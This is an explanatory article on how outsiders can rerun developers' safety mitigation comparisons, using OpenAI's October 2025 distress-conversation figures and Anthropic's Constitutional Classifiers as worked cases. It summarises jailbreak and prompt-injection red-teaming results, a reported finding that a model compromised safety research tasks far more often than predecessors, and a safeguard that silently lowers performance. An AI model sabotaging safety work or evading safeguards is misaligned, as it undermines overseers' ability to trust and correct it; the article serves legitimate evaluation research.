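# Reproducing developers' safety evaluations: what outside researchers need to rerun a mitigation comparison

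## What a mitigation comparison is, and what it means to rerun one

AI developers test their models for harmful behaviour before release. They publish many of the results in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its abilities, its safety tests and the measures the developer took to reduce harm. These measures are called mitigations or safeguards. A mitigation comparison runs the same test with and without a mitigation and reports the difference. Developers rely on these comparisons when they claim that a mitigation made a model safer, so outside researchers who want to check the claim need to know how the developer ran the comparison.

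A hypothetical developer has trained a chat model to refuse dangerous requests and wants to know how much the training helped. Its staff write 200 prompts, each asking for something the model should not provide, such as a phishing email. They send the same prompts to a version of the model without the safety training and a version with it. The first gives 60 unsafe answers and the second gives 12. The system card reports that safety training cut the rate of unsafe answers from 30% to 6%.

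The version without the training is the unmitigated comparison model, which system cards also call the "baseline" or "pre-mitigation model". The version with the training is the mitigated system, which also includes any filters and instructions added to the model. The 200 prompts are the test set. The grader is the person or model that sorted the 400 answers into safe and unsafe. The running conditions are everything the staff fixed at test time: the exact model version, the system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before the user's message), filters, tools, the settings that control randomness, and the number of attempts at each prompt. When the prompts are deliberate attempts to obtain harmful output, the attack success rate is the share that the grader counts as successful. The reported difference here is 24 percentage points, which is also a cut of 80%. If a card gives only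 the 80%, readers can't tell whether the rate fell from 60% to 12% or from 5% to 1%.

Published comparisons have the same parts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test with harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Anthropic ran it once through its API, the interface through which programmers use the model, with no system prompt, and once on its consumer site with a near-final version of the site's system prompt. The share of harmless responses rose from 94.67% to 99.53%. The mitigation is the system prompt, and Anthropic attributes the increase to the safety instructions in it. That is probably right, though the comparison tested the prompt only as a whole.

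### Why the difference matters more than the final score

Suppose the invented system card had given only the 6%. The safety training may have produced that figure. Or the model may be too weak to write a convincing phishing email, so that its attempts came out harmless. Or the prompts were so mild that hardly any model would have answered them dangerously. In the last two cases the unmitigated comparison model would have scored low as well: with 13 unsafe answers out of 200 instead of 60, the training would have bought half a percentage point. (The comparison would not reveal which of the two explanations was right. That takes harder prompts, or a separate test of what the model can do.)

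Results for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, show that the final score can be a poor guide to the difference safeguards make. The news site VentureBeat reported the results, which come from the February 2026 system card and concern prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an AI agent reads. In a constrained coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts without safeguards, so a score of 0% with safeguards would have been no evidence that they worked. Against an agent operating a graphical interface, the breach rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards helped even though the protected system still failed more often than not.

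The unmitigated result also bears on what a developer can safely release. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) compare the unmitigated model's abilities with the mitigated model's refusals. If a model refuses reliably and has no dangerous abilities underneath, it is probably safe to publish its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, because anyone who removes the refusals gains little. If a model with the same refusal score does have dangerous abilities, the developer may be able to offer it through a restricted API but should not release the weights. Bowen and colleagues also consider a model that often complies but has no dangerous abilities. It may be fit to release as it is, with a warning about its more capable successor.

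A mitigation can also lower the rate of harm by making the model refuse nearly everything, so a careful comparison needs a second test set of harmless requests. In Anthropic's test of this kind, the refusal rate for benign requests on sensitive subjects rose from 0% to 0.34% with the system prompt in place, a small increase compared with the improvement on harmful requests.

### How mitigations enter a model, and which ones an outsider can switch off

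Developers can intervene as early as the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, a 2025 paper on filtering pretraining data, treats the filtering as a safeguard built into the model itself. Later, in safety training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower set of examples, and they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers serve as the reward. When the model is in use, they can add a system prompt and filters, typically classifiers that check inputs or outputs and block those that look harmful.

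Most developers of leading models combine several of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term defence-in-depth for layering independent safeguards so that if one fails, others still prevent harm. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Layering complicates any comparison, because "without the mitigation" may mean without one layer or without all of them. It also means that a user who sees only a refusal cannot always tell whether it came from the model's own weights or from a separate classifier that triggers an automatic reply, as Bowen and colleagues note.

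An outsider can switch off almost none of these mitigations on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers. The effects of data filtering and safety training are in the weights, which the outsider does not have, and the filters run on machines the outsider does not control. The system prompt is a partial exception, since API customers can often leave it out. That is still not enough to reproduce Anthropic's comparison, because the company ran both halves without the additional safeguards it applies in production, such as real-time probes, and an ordinary customer cannot remove those. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, but Anthropic gives direct access to the more permissive Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations.

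If a model's weights are downloadable, however, researchers can run it without the developer's filters and can often train away its refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) is about the difference between open models as released and the same models with their safeguards removed. Filtering the training data is a more resistant safeguard, because neither of these steps gives the model the information that was left out.

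Outside researchers with a contract can sometimes test versions of a model without its mitigations. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly tested mitigated versions through APIs. By September 2026, Anthropic was engaging external evaluators to test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. It also keeps a helpful-only model, which follows instructions and has no safeguards. Researchers without a contract still mostly have access only to mitigated versions.

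### Re-analysis, rerun, replication and audit

A researcher who doubts the fall from 60 to 12 can check it in several ways, each of which requires different materials and reveals different faults.

The rerun that takes the least work is re-analysis, in which the researcher goes back over the developer's raw results. For example, a researcher given a file of 400 graded answers might find that 20 of the "safe" answers from the mitigated system are error messages, so the true figure is 12 out of 180. Re-analysis finds errors in calculation and labelling, which do get published. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, two days after publication. Figures in three sections had carried the wrong model name, and the text had given the wrong effort setting for the model's best result on one benchmark. Anyone with the raw results could have caught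 errors like these.

A rerun repeats the experiment. The researcher sends the same 200 prompts to the same two systems under the same running conditions, uses the same grader, and gets, say, 57 and 31. Both sets of counts are correct, but the setup was fragile and the original 12 was partly luck. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often prompts flipped between refusal and compliance when the temperature stayed the same. The mean rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Evaluators using different random seeds could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. This makes it risky to run each prompt only once, and a rerun is the most direct way to find out whether a given result has this problem.

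Reruns require the most from the developer. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) use a sample claim much like the invented one, that training from human feedback reduces toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model. They say a reviewer needs the training configuration, the reward model (which scores answers during training), the evaluation pipeline and the base model itself to evaluate the claim. Developers almost never release the reward model or the pipeline. The problem extends beyond safety tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 system card. Some depend on internal testing frameworks, or on configurations that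 the public API does not offer.

A rerun also repeats any flaws in the original test. If the prompts were poorly chosen or the grader was too lenient, a faithful rerun will return 60 and 12 again. Replication tests the same claim with new data, models or methods. For example, the researcher might write 200 new prompts on the same subjects and find 58 unsafe answers without the training and 49 with it. The developer's figures may be accurate for its own prompts, but the broader claim that the training removes most unsafe answers would look false. That claim could still be true, because the new prompts might be harder or of a different kind. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the National Academies, the United States' main scientific advisory body, explains that a replication can fail because of error, fraud or a real source of variation that nobody knew about,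 and that it takes further work to find out which.

An audit examines how the developer did the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures. For the invented comparison, an auditor would check who chose the 200 prompts, whether anyone dropped some after seeing the results, and whether the training data contained them. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) carried out a review of this type, though less formal than the definition suggests, when OpenAI was preparing to release its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI had fine-tuned models for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that others might do with them. METR read OpenAI's draft paper on this work, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests on an earlier model, then met the researchers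 and made 17 recommendations. It did not attempt an overall assessment of the model's capabilities.

Some errors in a developer's report can be detected only with internal records. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained the model on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, when the training had also used the public test set. The published scores came from a separate, semi-private set on which Anthropic did not train, so a recount would have found no error and a rerun would have returned much the same scores. The company itself corrected the statement, but an outsider would have needed the training records to find the error.

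### Reproducibility and replicability

Much of the literature calls these activities reproduction and replication, but organizations have used the two words in opposite ways. The National Academies define reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same input data, methods, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each obtained their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, adopted the opposite usage in 2016. The National Academies pointed out that this contradicted the practice of computational science and several other fields. In 2020, ACM announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* that it was swapping the two terms.

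| What the second team uses | National Academies, 2019 | ACM badges to May 2020 | ACM badges since |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original authors' materials | Reproducibility | Results Replicated | Results Reproduced |
| Its own data or materials | Replicability | Results Reproduced | Results Replicated |

An older paper with a "Results Replicated" badge may therefore have passed only the weaker check.

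Neither definition was written with chatbots in mind, and a rerun of a mitigation comparison falls somewhere between them because the prompts are the same but the answers are new. For reproducibility, the National Academies in many cases expect almost bit-for-bit agreement, which suits a recount of the developer's file but is too strict for a model that samples its words. The ACM's wording fits better because it describes a different team obtaining the measurement "with stated precision", using the same procedure and measuring system, over multiple trials. The ACM's earlier rules, in *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), did not require exact agreement either. Results had to match within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, and the differences could not change a paper's main claims. By that standard, a rerun that returned 57 and 14 would support the invented developer's claim.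 The one that returned 57 and 31 would still show the training helping, but by much less than the developer claimed in the system card.

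## Breaking a published safety claim into comparisons that can be tested

Developers often publish a safety claim as one sentence with one number, while the evidence behind it comes from several experiments. To rerun them, a researcher first needs to find out which experiments support the claim and what the developer compared in each.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to do part of this work themselves. Under their proposal, anyone submitting a paper with a frontier safety claim to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS would attach a claim inventory. It would list each claim with its scope, the materials a reviewer needs and the sources of uncertainty, such as a model that has changed since the test. System cards rarely come with anything like it, but an outsider can compile one from the published text:

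1. Copy the claim word for word and collect every figure that supports it, including those in footnotes and companion documents.
2. Give each figure its own row with six entries: the mitigated system, the comparison model, the test set, the measure (what exactly the developer counted), the grader and the size of the effect.
3. Where the developer published a rate for each system, write down both and work out the change in failures. A rise in compliance from 80% to 90% sounds modest, but it halves the failures.
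4. Mark every entry the developer left out. If the context suggests an answer, enter it as a guess, because a rerun may later fail on exactly that point.

Two figures come from the same comparison only if their first five entries match. If the comparison model or the data differs, the figures measure different things, and there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also separate descriptive claims (a model reached a certain score) from normative ones (a model is safe enough, or a mitigation is adequate). Only descriptive claims belong in the rows, because a rerun can confirm that a model complied in 92% of conversations but not that this rate is good enough for release.

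### OpenAI's claim about sensitive conversations

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT's default model, released on 3 October, had cut responses falling short of its desired behaviour by 65–80% in conversations with people in distress. The evidence is in a blog post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and a three-page technical supplement, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The blog post covers three subjects: severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI offers three kinds of evidence for each.

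On mental health, OpenAI first looked at production traffic (real conversations between users and ChatGPT). It estimates that the update reduced the rate of non-compliant responses in challenging conversations by 65%. The comparison model, identified in a footnote, is the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 15 August.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated responses to challenging conversations. They found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model (n=677), but this comparison was with GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced as ChatGPT's default.

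Finally, OpenAI ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, with language models as graders. The new model complied in 92% of them and the August version in 27%. Failures therefore fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%. Compliance rose by 65 percentage points, which matches the 65% from production traffic only by coincidence, so neither figure confirms the other.

OpenAI reported the other two subjects in the same way. The last column below puts every result in the same unit.

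| Subject | Evidence | Comparison model | Published result | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Production traffic | GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% fewer | 65% |
| Mental health | Clinicians (n=677) | GPT-4o | 39% fewer | 39% |
| Mental health | Automated test | GPT-5 of 15 August | 27% to 92% compliant | about 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Production traffic | Probably GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% fewer | 65% |
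| Self-harm and suicide | Clinicians (n=630) | GPT-4o | 52% fewer | 52% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Automated test | "Previous GPT-5 model" | 77% to 91% compliant | about 61% |
| Emotional reliance | Production traffic | Probably GPT-5 of 15 August | About 80% fewer | about 80% |
| Emotional reliance | Clinicians (n=507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer | 42% |
| Emotional reliance | Automated test | GPT-5 of 15 August | 50% to 97% compliant | about 94% |

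The entries marked "probably" are guesses of the kind described in step 4. OpenAI attached its footnote about the August baseline to the mental health figure and wrote that it applies to "all these changes", which most likely includes the other two production estimates.

The headline range of 65–80% is the range of the three production estimates. The other six results fall outside it, four below and two above, and the nine together run from 39% to 94%. All nine show an improvement, which is decent evidence that the October model handles these conversations better than its predecessors did, but the size of the improvement varies by comparison.

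The differences need not mean that anyone made a mistake. OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version of GPT-5 had a lot of room to improve. The clinicians' baseline was GPT-4o, which may have done better on these conversations than the August version, leaving less room for improvement. Or the clinicians may have been stricter than the automated graders. Running the automated test on GPT-4o or asking clinicians to rate the August model would help to separate these explanations, but OpenAI published neither result.

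Another problem with the production figure for self-harm is that OpenAI attributes the 65% reduction to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. The post also mentions wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks and the re-routing of sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, but it doesn't specify which of these count as the additional safeguards. A researcher who tests the model alone through the API is testing only part of that system and should not expect to find the same reduction.

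### The comparison model was an earlier release

None of the nine rows compares ChatGPT with an unmitigated model. GPT-4o and the August version of GPT-5 were both public products, and the August version already had safety training and complied in 77% of the conversations in the self-harm test. The rows therefore measure changes between releases, not the total harm OpenAI's mitigations prevent, which could be far greater.

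A weak earlier release can also make an update look better than it is. The August version complied in only 27% of the mental health conversations, so part of the 89% reduction reflects how poorly that version did on that test. A developer that releases a weak safeguard and then repairs it can report a larger improvement than one whose safeguard worked well from the start.

An outsider also cannot assume that two releases differ only in the mitigation of interest. OpenAI reported results on subjects unrelated to distress as well. The share of responses without disallowed content rose from 78.5% to 91.0% for exploitative sexual content and from 65.3% to 70.6% for threatening harassment, but fell from 93.3% to 92.5% for extremism. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. The small declines may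 be partly chance. The large gain on sexual content is harder to dismiss as chance, and it suggests that the update changed more than the model's response to people in distress. "The October update" is therefore a better label for the mitigated system than "the mental health training".

### What OpenAI published and what it left out

The next table sorts the six entries by type of evidence.

| Entry | Production traffic | Clinicians' ratings | Automated test |
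|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigated system | October update; for self-harm, also unspecified safeguards | "New GPT-5 model" | Version of 3 October |
| Comparison model | Version of 15 August, stated once | GPT-4o, exact version missing | Version of 15 August |
| Test set | Conversations, number and dates missing | Conversations missing, n given | Conversations missing, "more than 1,000" per subject |
| Measure | Full compliance with OpenAI's internal guides, which are missing | "Undesired" responses, rating instructions missing | Two descriptions that differ |
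| Grader | Missing | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Language models, names and instructions missing |
| Size of effect | Percentage reduction only | Percentage reduction only | Both rates, no margin of error |

The automated test is the closest to one an outside researcher could rerun, because OpenAI named both versions and gave both rates. But they would still lack the conversations to send and the grader to score the replies. The only data in the addendum that anyone can download is SimpleQA, which is unrelated to the safety claim.

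OpenAI appears to define the measure by two different standards. In the blog post, it describes the 92% as the share of responses "compliant with our desired behaviors". In the addendum, it gives 0.926 for what is almost certainly the same test, but defines the measure as the share of responses without content that its policies disallow. A curt reply that changes the subject may contain nothing disallowed, but it would hardly count as desired behaviour from a model that OpenAI trained to recognise distress and guide people towards help. A researcher who writes a new grader has to choose one standard, and the choice could change the result substantially.

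The self-harm results also differ between the two documents. In the blog post, compliance rises from 77% to 91%. The addendum has two self-harm categories. The score rises from 87.4% to 93.3% for users' intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions. The blog post's starting figure of 77% is lower than both of the addendum's, so it cannot be an average of them and must come from different conversations or a different way of scoring. Failures fall by 61% in the blog post and by 47% and 44% in the two addendum categories, which brings the total to eleven effect sizes for one update.

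The clinicians' results are hard to weigh because OpenAI gave only the relative change. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, and OpenAI reports that clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses, so n appears to count responses and not conversations. How many came from each model is missing. Suppose half of the 677 mental health responses came from each. If undesired responses fell from 50% to 30.5%, chance could hardly explain the difference. A fall from 10% to 6.1% is also a 39% reduction, but with samples this small the usual 95% margin of error would just include no improvement at all. Since the conversations were hard ones, the failure rate was probably nearer 50% than 10%. Two published percentages would have removed the doubt. (The clinicians also disagreed with one another on roughly a quarter of responses.)

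Production traffic is the least accessible of the three, with good reason, because the conversations are private and concern people in crisis. It is also hard for OpenAI to measure because the relevant messages are rare. The company estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking. To find enough of them, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms from its detection system. It warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, so even OpenAI might struggle to repeat the estimates behind its headline.

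Some of the compared models have since become harder to access. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 Instant, the model in the automated tests, to leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to retire legacy GPT AI models on ChatGPT despite expecting backlash*. OpenAI then emailed developers a *Deprecation notice* that listed "gpt-5-chat-latest", the API name for ChatGPT's GPT-5 model, for shutdown on 23 July 2026. GPT-4o also left ChatGPT in February, but OpenAI said it would stay available in the API. If OpenAI published the clinicians' conversations now, an outsider might be able to run the GPT-4o baseline but not the model that improved on it.

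### How common such gaps are

OpenAI disclosed more than most of its competitors do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, each worth one point. Eight companies described the mitigations they had trained into their flagship models, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well those mitigations worked. Those three each earned four of the five points for transparency about model mitigations, missing only the point for reproducibility, which none of the 13 companies earned. Only IBM made its evaluations of risk in general reproducible.

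The scoring was fairly careful. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the remaining 138 cases by discussion. Companies could contest their scores, and gained an average of almost ten points by clarifying or adding to what they had disclosed. But the models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the results cover practice before OpenAI's October claim and the 2026 system cards.

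The zero depends on how Wan and colleagues defined external reproducibility for the 2025 edition. They counted an evaluation as externally reproducible only if the developer openly releases the code and prompts, so a developer that shares everything with an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement gets no credit. The definition is lenient in another respect, because it does not require access to the comparison model. A company could therefore earn the point even if outsiders had no baseline to run. A stricter definition would also have produced a zero, but one that accepted a detailed description of the method might have given some companies the point.

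Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the Index as evidence that transparency has declined. Its best-known result is a fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the averages don't show how much of that fall comes from the companies and how much from the new questions. In 2025, 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, notes that the team deliberately set a higher standard for several indicators. Part of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%.

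Two studies from 2026 score individual claims, whereas the Index scores companies. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined whether an outsider could validate a claim using only the information released with it. The audit applied a custom six-field rubric to 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol and lack of access to the developer's evaluation setting. OpenAI's claim has all three problems.

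Chaudhury's question is the closest of any here to what someone planning a rerun needs to know, but the figure is uncertain. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and even if the 61 claims were a random sample, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 13% to 33%. The figure also depends a good deal on the rule that only information accompanying a claim counts. Under that rule, a claim fails even if the missing detail is in a separate paper or the developer would have supplied it on request.

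Mahule (2026), in *From Claims to Compliance*, examined a larger and more mixed sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Overall, 38.1% of claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

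Those two figures leave 45.6% of safety claims in the middle of the scale. A report could therefore accurately put the share of supported safety claims at 72% or at about a quarter, depending on whether it counts partial support. "Well supported" is also a weaker standard than "possible to rerun", since a developer can back a claim with good evidence and still keep the prompts private. Mahule's 26.3% and Chaudhury's 21% measure different things in different samples, so neither confirms the other. Mahule's comparison within the study is more useful, because safety claims scored lower than the sample as a whole on the same scale, and that gap does not depend on matching another study's rubric.

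Simula's analysis of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers fewer documents in more depth. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They examined how the companies report their results and did not test the models. Besides the benchmark results that outsiders cannot reproduce, they found declines in safety under reassuring headlines. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute included in the card, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's summary gives only this ratio, without the underlying rates. The new model and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection and at handling self-harm risks.

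Simula rates Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for providing more information on how its models compare with others and on contamination, which occurs when test material ends up in the training data. The researchers also say that Anthropic no longer discloses some details about contamination that it used to give. They describe a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without notifying the user. A researcher who unknowingly encounters this safeguard during a rerun is testing a different system from the one described in the card. A close reading like Simula's picks up such problems, which a checklist would probably miss, but it also depends more on the readers' judgement and on which cards they chose for comparison.

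The rating of OpenAI's October claim depends heavily on the scoring method. On the Transparency Index, it would probably earn the point for publishing how well a mitigation works but miss the one for reproducibility. It would most likely get the middle score on a three-point scale like Mahule's, and it would fail a test like Chaudhury's. The result also depends on what an auditor counts as a claim. An auditor who enters all nine rows instead of only the headline would record nine failures instead of one, enough to noticeably change the percentage in a sample of 61.

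## Choosing and describing the unmitigated comparison model

OpenAI's October figures compared one product with another. To find out what a mitigation does, a developer needs a version of the model without it, and there are several ways to get one. In the invented phishing test, each of these versions would probably produce a count other than 60, even with the same prompts and grader.

### Six candidates

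| Comparison model | How the developer gets it | What the difference measures | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base model | Stops after pretraining, when the model has only learnt to continue text | All later training together | The ability to follow instructions |
| Checkpoint from before safety training | Saves a copy of the weights partway through | Safety training and everything that came with or after it | The amount of training, and so perhaps ability |
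| Helpful-only model | Leaves out the training to refuse, or trains a finished model to stop refusing | Training to refuse | Side effects of training to comply |
| Same model, filters off | Switches off the classifiers around the model | The filters | Nothing in the weights |
| Twin trained on unfiltered data | Repeats pretraining without the data filter | Data filtering | Chance variation between training runs, and any text that replaced the filtered material |
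| Previous release | Already has it | Everything that changed between releases | Abilities, training data and other mitigations |

The base model can give harmless answers simply because it hasn't been trained to answer requests. Asked for a phishing email, it may continue with three more requests of the same kind, which a grader would count as safe. Later training teaches the model to answer requests, which makes harmful output more likely, and to refuse some of them, which makes it less likely. A comparison with the base model measures only the combined effect.

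A checkpoint from just before safety training would avoid this, but it may not exist. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train a model to refuse at the same time as they train it to do other things. In that case, they have to make a helpful-only model specially for the evaluation.

The result of the comparison depends on how the developer makes the unmitigated model. If the developer leaves out the training to refuse, the comparison measures the effect of that training. If the developer instead takes a finished model and trains it to comply, the gap between the two systems also includes the effect of the training to comply. A model that nobody trained to refuse or comply might refuse a few of the 200 phishing prompts, while one trained to comply would refuse none.

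A twin is the most direct test of data filtering, but it requires a second pretraining run. Using the previous release requires no extra training, and outsiders can often access it. However, as with OpenAI's October update, that comparison can't isolate the effect of a single mitigation.

### Filters on and off: Constitutional Classifiers

Switching off the filters gives the cleanest comparison of the six, because the model has the same weights with and without them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) made this comparison at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They used these examples to train two classifiers, one for the user's input and one that scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

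For the main automated test, the team took ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them with a wide range of jailbreaks, prompting tricks to get past a model's safeguards. They set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these on its own and 95% with the classifiers. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports this result as a drop in the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

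Sharma and colleagues call the baseline "unguarded", but it had been through Anthropic's normal safety training. The 82-point difference therefore measures what the classifiers add to safety training, and the 86% is not the failure rate of a model with no mitigations. The 14% is also a poor measure of how well safety training works in general, because the team had removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Because of this selection, a helpful-only model would score close to 100% on the remaining prompts.

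In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared four configurations on a random 10% of the prompts from a paid red-teaming programme, in which outsiders had tried to break an earlier version of the system.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Safety-trained model | about 14% |
| Safety-trained model with input classifier | 2% |
| Safety-trained model with both classifiers | 0.5% |

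Even the helpful-only model gave few harmful answers to these prompts, which makes safety training appear to achieve very little. Sharma and colleagues think this happened because the red teamers were trying to get past classifiers, often by rewording a dangerous question until it looked innocent. Safety-trained versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 86% of one set of prompts and 14% of the other. The prompts, the version of Sonnet and the grader's threshold all changed between the two experiments, so naming the baseline is not enough to make its score meaningful.

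Researchers need to choose and describe the mitigated system with the same care. In the paper's best-known result, 183 active red teamers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all questions in a field. That prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's consumer site. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a later version, so the two results don't describe the same system. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a classifier-guarded Sonnet in February 2025, one of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has since developed a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which it describes as more robust and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

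The blog post gives the test set as 10,000 synthetic prompts, and the paper gives the held-out set as 5,681, yet their percentages agree. The post may be counting the full set, but anyone planning a rerun needs to know which prompts the percentages cover. The grader scored each answer by how much of the detail in a helpful-only model's answers it contained. An outside researcher with access to Sonnet both with and without classifiers would therefore still need those helpful-only answers, or the scoring guides the team made from them.

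### The argument for reporting both results

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report results both with and without mitigations because the two measure different things. The unmitigated result estimates what an attacker could do if the mitigations failed, which could happen through a jailbreak, a fine-tuning service that lets customers train the refusals away, or theft of the weights. The mitigated result estimates what someone can get from the model as released. Both are lower bounds, since testers may miss a better prompt or jailbreak.

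Together they give the release advice outlined earlier, here in full:

| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Probably safe to offer through an API and as open weights | May be safe to release, but the mitigations need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous abilities found | May be safe through a restricted API. Keep the weights secure, and don't offer fine-tuning without very reliable safeguards | Don't release in any form until the mitigations improve |

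*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses thresholds of 60% accuracy on a chemistry test and 20% compliance with dangerous requests, and describes both as arbitrary. Its framework is mainly about misuse by people and, as the paper acknowledges, is much less useful for models that might deceive their developers.

One objection is that a single good argument for safety is enough. Developers often organise their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. They could show either that the unmitigated model can't do anything dangerous or that the released version refuses reliably even under attack, and either would be enough. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also guide strategy. Measuring refusal rates on a harmless model is an early test of mitigations that a later model will need, and knowing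 the unmitigated abilities of a model that refuses reliably helps everyone prepare for when its safeguards fail.

This reply gives fair reasons to collect the second result, but it does not show that a release decision made without that result is unsound. The argument for reporting both results is stronger when the developer claims that a mitigation made the model safer, because that is a claim about the difference the mitigation made.

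The other objection is about security. A helpful-only model is dangerous to keep, and a developer that makes one outside its normal training process, only to fill in a report, creates a new target for thieves. Bowen and colleagues answer that strong security and restricted access can deal with this. Their answer is brief, given that they also list breaches and insiders among the ways attackers might get unmitigated weights. How much the objection matters depends on the developer. Anthropic already makes helpful-only models for its own tests of dangerous abilities, so publishing a score from one adds little risk of theft. The objection is more serious for a small company that would have to build and guard such a model for the first time.

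### Why "unmitigated" needs a number

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed developers' reports in early 2025, only OpenAI gave a detailed comparison of models with and without mitigations, in its system card for o1. Google's dangerous-capability tests for Gemini 1.5 covered only the mitigated model. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba published a cursory one for Qwen2. Meta said it had found no meaningful help to malicious actors from Llama 3.1 405B, but did not make clear which version it had tested.

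Even when a developer tested a less restricted model, the label could be misleading. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous knowledge, but Bowen and colleagues could not tell how often those versions refused. Meta described some models in a cybersecurity evaluation as running "without guardrails", but they still refused requests. Meta may have switched off only the outer filters and left the trained refusals in place.

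Bowen and colleagues propose a behavioural standard, under which a pre-mitigation model complies with every request it is able to help with. Few real models will meet this standard perfectly, so it is useful to publish how far the baseline falls short. Suppose the invented developer's baseline refused 40 of the 200 phishing prompts and gave 60 unsafe answers to the other 160. The published unsafe-answer rate would be 30%. If the model had answered the 40 refused prompts as it answered the rest, the rate would have been 37.5%, and if all 40 answers had been unsafe, it would have been 50%. With the mitigated system at 6%, the effect of the training could be anywhere from 24 to 44 percentage points, a range readers can't work out without the refusal count. The upper half of that range is more likely, because models tend to refuse the worst requests.

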